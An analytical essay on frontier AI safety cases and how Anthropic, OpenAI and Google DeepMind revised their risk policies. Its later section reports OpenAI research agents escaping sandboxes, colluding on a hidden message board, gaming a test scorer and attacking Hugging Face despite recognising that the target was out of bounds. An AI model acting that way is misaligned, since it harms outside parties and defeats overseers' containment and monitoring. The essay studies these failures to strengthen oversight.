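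In this model, safeguards work only by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five answers a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it.

In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 deaths. If the average chance of success is 0.1 percent without the assistant, 2 percent with an unprotected one and 0.3 percent with a protected one, the expected deaths per year are 20, 400 and 60. The protected assistant adds 40 deaths a year, which is within a limit of 50. But if the experts underestimated the number of attempts and there are actually 40 a year, it adds 80 and exceeds the limit. The red team's work is equally good in both cases, so the result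 depends on the experts' guess about the number of attempts.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious values. If the values are too cautious, the model will keep raising false alarms. Goemans and colleagues' objection to numbers therefore still has some force. But numbers let critics see which estimate they disagree with and recalculate the result, which they can't do with a word like "low".

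A passing result before release may not hold afterward, because many more people will look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer keeps testing during deployment and promises to correct any problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer everything. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because attackers need time to finish their work.

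That margin depends on the parameters Clymer and colleagues chose and on the harm taking a long time to carry out. If an attacker could do serious damage with a few answers in a few days, a month would be much too slow. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. The method is also hard to apply when there are many routes to harm, because the red team's requests have to represent all of them. Both limits make it better suited to the biological scenario than to much of cybercrime.

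The finished safety case has one top claim, that the assistant does not raise risk above the limit, and three claims that support it. One is the result of the measurements and the model. The other two get much less attention. They are that the assistant could raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along the chosen path, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

The claim about novices sets the scope of the whole case, and its only support is experts' interpretation of capability tests. If the model could also help an expert laboratory, the claim would be false, and the measurements would no longer support the conclusion.

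Clymer and colleagues base the claim that the safeguards will stay in place on the developer's commitments and on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's experience shows that this is not enough. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company disclosed the lapse in August 2026 and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an Argentine news report, the lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people whom outside suppliers used to evaluate the models.

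The protection was missing from one route to the models, though no attacker had removed it, and Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. When it went back over the exchanges, it found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations, about one in 111,000. It reviewed by hand those that came from outside the company and were not tests of its defences, and said that none clearly gave anyone significant help towards a chemical or biological weapon. That is reassuring about the outcome, but a safety case that relied on the classifiers would have been wrong about them for those eleven months. An automatic check that the classifiers are running on every route to the model would be better evidence.

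### Arguing that a model will not sabotage its developer

The danger from misalignment depends on what the model is inclined to do, what it is able to do, and whether people would catch it. There is no group of attackers whose size and patience experts can estimate.

Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In it, the company would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. This was a sensible response to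 a threshold that had become hard to measure, because the company could argue its case about the risks without first settling whether the model had crossed it.

The first such report was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

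Since February 2026 the company has covered misalignment in its broader Risk Reports, for reasons that belong to the history of its policy. In the first of them, Anthropic chose to concentrate on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. Its section on misalignment has the form of a safety case, with eight numbered claims:

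- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Known misalignment has low expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
- They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown, general misalignment.
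- The threat modelling is sufficient.
- The risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

The most important claim about unknown, general misalignment is that it is very unlikely, because safeguards described as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe are acceptable only if that claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a 2 percent chance of being misaligned in this way, and that safeguards had a 60 percent chance of preventing the resulting catastrophe. The remaining risk would be at most 0.8 percent. If the chance of misalignment were 20 percent, the same safeguards would leave a risk of up to 8 percent.

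Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each weaker on its own: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they don't all share the same flaw. Models' ability to recognize when people are testing them might be such a flaw, because it could affect both the new assessment and the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

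In its Risk Report, Anthropic chooses pathways to harm based on where it thinks the danger is greatest. It expects sabotage to matter first inside AI companies, so it separates harm that arises there from harm through outside use, which it considers less likely. It also separates reversible harms from irreversible ones, and treats widespread, low-level underperformance as a separate case. It then assesses the risk of each pathway.

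Anthropic deserves credit for stating openly that its threat modelling is sufficient and that this claim needs support. But it spends about two pages on this claim and nine on the claim about covert capabilities. If the threat modelling missed an important pathway, those nine pages may not help, because the company will have looked for the wrong capabilities.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document. Without numbers, the size of that change is hard to judge. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now score near the maximum on its best tests. It consulted 31 specialists about research outside AI, including chips, robotics and military systems.

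Outsiders have partly endorsed these conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by thezvi from autumn 2026, summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude might well find errors that people had missed, but its approval should count for little, since a model with hidden goals might approve the assessment too. Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence.

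### What the policies require

The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each require a document that meets part of this definition.

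| Document | When the company writes it | What it has to show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | The overall level of risk from its models, and whether their benefits justify it | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Report | When a model needs safeguards because it has reached a threshold | That the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
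| Google DeepMind's safety case | When a model reaches a critical capability level | That the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level | A corporate governance body |

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a safety case in substance, at least on misalignment. The company sets out claims, evidence and limitations, and must explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together. But it writes about its models as a group instead of one system in one setting. It also assesses whether the benefits justify the risks rather than whether the system is safe, so a model could pose a substantial risk and still pass if Anthropic thought its benefits were greater.

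The "strong arguments" that Anthropic describes for each threshold would be much closer to safety cases, but they are part of its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. This is a step towards third-party judgment, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

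OpenAI's Safeguards Reports contain many parts of a safety case. For a planned deployment, the company lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, describes how well the safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. This connects scenarios to evidence more directly than a general account of the company's protections would. But OpenAI's framework doesn't require a separate argument that the list of routes to harm is complete, and it doesn't require a Safeguards Report for models below its thresholds. For those models, the test results have to serve as the inability argument. OpenAI doesn't have to state the assumptions that connect these results to safety, though Goemans and colleagues would have it do so.

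Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" for the document its policy requires. Google DeepMind (2025), which introduced the company's current process for deployments, defined it as an "assessable argument" that the company had reduced the severe risks linked to a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. General release goes ahead only if the governance body approves the case, and the company continues to review and update it afterwards. This requirement matches the definition best of the three because it covers one model and one decision, and calls for an explicit argument that the company must maintain.

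The weakness of Google DeepMind's process is that the company itself writes the safety case, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and approves the result. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the latest version still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. HSE could stop an oil company from running a platform by refusing to accept its safety case, but Google DeepMind's process gives no one outside the company that power.

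## How do policies change as models become more capable?

A company that approves its own safety cases can usually also change the policy they are based on. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow over time because the company keeps old versions online with dated notes on the changes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The table leaves out version 3.2, which changed the oversight of outside reviews but not the dangers the policy covers.

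| Version | In force from | Change to the scenarios that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First thresholds, including one for models that copy themselves |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Self-copying only prompts more testing; AI research gets a threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
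| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | All sophisticated insiders fall outside the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; sabotage by an AI system gets its own threshold |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold refers to overall progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes cases where overall progress stays level or slows |

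### The first revisions

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own would have needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had described required ASL-3 protection. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and dropped the promise that ASL-2, the basic security standard, would protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

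Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. These programmes already employ scientists, so trials with novices would provide little evidence of whether a model had reached the threshold.

The same version split a single AI research threshold into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was full automation of entry-level research work, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective computing power. The two need different evidence. A developer can test for the first by giving a model a junior researcher's tasks, but detecting the second requires measuring the progress of the developer's whole research effort. AI R&D-4 later required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about misalignment.

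Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It had found that thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, so it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. That is a fair reason, but the change meant that the company no longer had to plan for the next danger in advance and had to review its thresholds only when models already needed more protection.

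### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must cover. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's reasons depend on the threat models behind the standard. For biological and chemical weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For AI research, it was mainly worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

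The second reason is convincing, but the first is incomplete. An employee who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model, and the company cannot fix a leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. Theft can be less likely than a jailbreak and still be likely enough to matter. If 20 employees could steal the model and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it that year is about 2 percent. Anthropic may have had good grounds for a much lower estimate, but a safety case would need to give them.

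The timing also counts against the change, because a company that narrows a security standard just before having to meet it gives people reason to suspect that it could not meet the old one. Anthropic did not explain the timing in the changelog or in the note on its website.

Anthropic's policy now covers insiders again, but as a recommendation to the industry rather than a commitment. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help towards a catastrophe. The controls would also have to apply to the chief executive.

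### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of the if-then structure that the company had used since 2023. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement.

By early 2026, Anthropic's tests no longer clearly showed how risky its models were. The models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had already met the same problem in AI research, where it had found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

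The company had applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rival companies to act, and its uncertainty weakened that argument.

The second reason was that the US federal government had prioritized competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had expected governments to see the danger as models improved. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND described that level of security as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community.

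Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with the "strong arguments" that a developer should be able to make. It rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which it saw as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The most important change concerns when Anthropic must stop. Under the earlier versions, as GovAI describe them, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated research threshold:

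- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

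Neither applies in a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worried Anthropic. The company also expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. It remains free to pause for other reasons and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead largely because others pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

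The rewrite also gave AI sabotage its own threshold. Version 2 dealt with misalignment mainly through its threshold for automated research, so the company had to make an affirmative case only once a model could do a junior researcher's job. Version 3's sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access. A model that is mediocre at research but has broad access to the company's code could therefore come within scope, so the new policy is broader in this respect.

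### Did Anthropic break its promises?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on 1 April 2026, the blogger thezvi argued that people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He gave the company credit for announcing the new policy before it had to act against the old one. Two days later, in a second post with the same title, he described the new document as a plan, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic could change it at any time. He also cited the view of Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-government would largely have failed if the company did not at least meet its own recommendations while it was ahead.

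Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the rewrite, answered much of this on the day of the release. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself. According to thezvi, Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific ones and that aspirational goals work better.

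The reply is correct about the text, and METR's original 2023 proposal also allowed for a developer that faced reckless competitors. But version 2.2's opening summary still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, and a reader could reasonably take that literally. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others pressed on, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the commitment because it expected to face that choice, before it had tested whether it could keep the commitment.

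The record is mixed on the broader charge that Anthropic loosened its commitments whenever they began to constrain it. Version 2.2 fits the charge well. Version 3.0 fits it only in part, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hard to keep. But version 2.1 added thresholds, Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could not rule out the need for it, and version 3 keeps those protections as a minimum. Anthropic seems to keep the promises it can manage and rewrite the ones it expects to be unable to keep. Either way, a promise about future safeguards is weak evidence in a safety case if the developer may withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

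### Redefining the thresholds in 2026

Anthropic then revised the AI research threshold twice in just over four months. In version 3.0, the threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the first meaning.

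Suppose AI tools double the work each researcher can do, but the company has no more computing power for experiments, so its models improve only 1.4 times as fast as before. This would cross the threshold on the productivity reading but fall well short of it under version 3.1. Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy, but in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

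Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but the overall pace does not rise. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue as it is, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones at an increasing pace. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

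Both revisions are defensible as definitions of runaway progress, but they made the definition harder to meet at a time when the company's models were getting close to meeting it. A measure of overall progress also gives late warning, because a faster trend appears only after the research that produced it is finished.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Under version 2.1, from 2025, the test was whether a model would substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The test is now whether a model could stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. A model might greatly increase the speed or scale of a programme that already employs such specialists, without replacing any of them. That help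 could have met the 2025 threshold but need not meet the present one. The new wording suits a threat model in which expertise is the main barrier, but it leaves out some of the danger if money, materials or time also hold attackers back.

### A threshold met by forecast

By the autumn of 2026, models were close enough to the AI research threshold for its exact wording to matter. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

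Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2 percent, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 can't settle whether the threshold was crossed.

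Anthropic's position changed within days, as documents for its stock market listing show. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. On 10 November, as Zinner found, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

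The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. Accepting forecasts is sensible because waiting for proof would mean acting late, but outsiders can't check this one. METR listed predictions about future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its report, and the filing does not identify the models or specify how much acceleration the company expects.

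Meeting the threshold in this way also exposes a gap in the policy's requirement for outside review. Anthropic must obtain a review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company has met the threshold through its forecasts but no present model has crossed it, a report on present models arguably does not require a review. METR's review shows that Anthropic may commission one anyway.

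Anthropic soon went beyond its written policy. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions as first steps that it hoped to formalize over time.

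The written policy may change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic is considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

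### Astra and the Critical threshold

In 2026 OpenAI reached a threshold for which it had not yet specified safeguards. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of any Critical-level model until it had specified them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls, but let other work continue, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The same month, OpenAI introduced its requirements for monitoring and for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*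 (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on when Astra reached the Critical threshold. If Astra reached it on 1 September, the August controls were already in place, and OpenAI could argue that it had specified its safeguards in time and did not have to halt development. But OpenAI had treated earlier models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that standard, Astra reached Critical by 7 August, and the framework called for a halt to all further development until the safeguards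 existed, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work.

It is also unclear whether the August controls were the safeguards that the framework required. When OpenAI introduced them, it acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, which it then set out to rewrite. OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its controls before release, so on balance it acted in the spirit of the rule, but it did not clearly follow the text. A partial pause may have been better than a full halt, because work on safeguards can require access to the model. Still, a halt that begins only with a formal rating gives little protection if the company can keep working while it decides on the rating.

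### Who can change a policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does not have a veto. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Outsiders can compare the texts afterwards but have no set period in which to object.

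About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether a change to a threshold was wise.

OpenAI's leadership decides on policy changes, and the board can reverse its decisions. State law gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its legal framework. Neither arrangement requires a company to wait between proposing a weaker threshold and relying on it.

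A company can also change what a threshold means in practice without amending its policy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under version 1.0 of its policy, it found that it had replaced the autonomy tests named there with ones it thought were stronger. The wording was ambiguous, and on one reading the company should have amended the policy first. Version 2.0 avoided this problem by not specifying tests in advance. This lets the company adopt better tests quickly, but outsiders can no longer see from the policy which results would count as crossing the threshold.

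### Must a developer reopen a finished safety case?

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not require an extra analysis, or the reopening of an existing report, when the company changes a threshold. The next scheduled report must apply the new threshold, but it may be up to six months away. The August 2026 Risk Report lists the revised thresholds for novel weapons and AI research in its introduction, more than two months after the first of them took effect.

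Google DeepMind's promise to keep a safety case up to date after deployment could include updating it when a threshold changes. Developers that follow the EU Code could also list a change to their own thresholds as one of the conditions under which their justification to the AI Office would fail.

A finished safety case still holds if the developer only raises a threshold, because a model below the old level is also below the new one. If the developer lowers the threshold, adds a scenario or changes what the threshold measures, the old case may no longer support its conclusion. For example, showing that a model saves a state weapons programme little time does not show that it couldn't replace a specialist whom another team lacks, which has been the test in Anthropic's threshold since version 3.3. For any of these last three changes, the developer should reopen the safety case for every model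 still in use before the new threshold takes effect.

Weakening a security standard causes a less obvious problem, because the wording of a safety case that cites the standard can stay true while its meaning changes. The ASL-3 standard began to cover fewer kinds of attackers on 14 May 2025, so the claim "The model's weights are protected to the ASL-3 standard" meant less from that day on. If the safety case itself lists the attackers the developer has planned for, a later edit to the policy can't remove one of them unnoticed.

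## What happens when an incident or a rival's release changes the risk?

A safety case can stop being true even if the developer doesn't edit its policy or release a stronger model. An accident can reveal a path to harm that the safety case left out, and a competitor's release can change what attackers can do. OpenAI had such an accident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

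### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that led the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI trained and tested its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of these sandboxes.

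On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that OpenAI used to install software. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet through the same service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant it was. Staff rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages, and the company restarted its hacking tests.

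By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and getting online again. Their test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 July they gained control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery of the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

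METR, which investigated independently with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, whereas OpenAI called attempts to look up solutions a primary cause. These accounts are compatible. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but their reasoning showed that they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

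Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but continued. One paused over this, and another then told it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline. A threat model limited to a single misaligned model would not cover this kind of pressure from other agents.

### What OpenAI's framework required during testing

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it needs safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment. It is unclear whether testing a research model counts as internal deployment, so a High-rated model could break out of a test before those safeguards were clearly required.

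The framework lets OpenAI cover such a model by choosing a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. But this works only if the company has already thought of the danger.

The framework's testing rules add to the risk. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. This is good practice for measuring capability, but the model is most dangerous during the test, when safety depends mostly on containment and monitoring. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools.

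OpenAI had partly covered this scenario in the framework but gave it too little weight. It had warned that a model skilled at hacking might escape its controls, but had not described hundreds of agents cooperating during a test to attack another company.

In the framework, OpenAI suggests five claims it could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The July incident was evidence against all five for the model involved.

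| Suggested claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harm on its own | Agents carried out an intrusion lasting several days without human direction |
| The model shows few signs of misaligned behaviour | Cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during training |
| The model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Some agents recognized that the target was probably out of bounds and continued |
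| Oversight detects and stops harmful actions | The decisive alert came eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's servers |
| The model lacks the access it would need | Agents reached the internet through an internal service |

A developer that counted these as five independent reasons for confidence would have been overconfident, because several of the claims failed together. The same skill at finding security flaws helped the agents get online, communicate and attack an outside company.

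The damage was far below the framework's severity floor, but that is a poor reason to leave the scenario out of a safety case, because agents with the same abilities could have reached a more dangerous target. OpenAI was right to call the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

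### Safety cases for training

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment, but it gave no date for the change. It had already tightened its procedures. For example, if monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

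OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and 11 days later it had still not made the planned update.

A second escape came on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time a monitoring model caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

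During that halt, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

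The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

1. The training team prepares a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
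3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company must immediately start a plan to pause all related runs.

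The dissent report is the most useful addition for scope, because a dissenter can use it to argue that the training team left out an attacker or a route to harm. The single veto also gives a worried reviewer more power than the Safety Advisory Group has under version 2, which only lets the group make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

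The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and excluded internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express noted. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's approach to all three stages. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Scenarios that OpenAI emphasizes | Who can stop or review the work |
|---|---|---|
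| Research, including training | Escaping a sandbox; reaching the internet; communicating with agents that should be isolated | Any senior reviewer can veto a frontier reinforcement-learning run |
| Internal deployment | Getting around restrictions; leaking data; sending sensitive information to unauthorized destinations | A safety review, which may go to the Safety Advisory Group |
| External deployment | The misuse and misalignment threats in the Preparedness Framework | A safety review and the framework's existing approval process |

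Internal deployment needs its own argument because employees may connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. A sandbox that contained the model during training would be no evidence that the model is safe with that access. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and monitoring during internal deployment.

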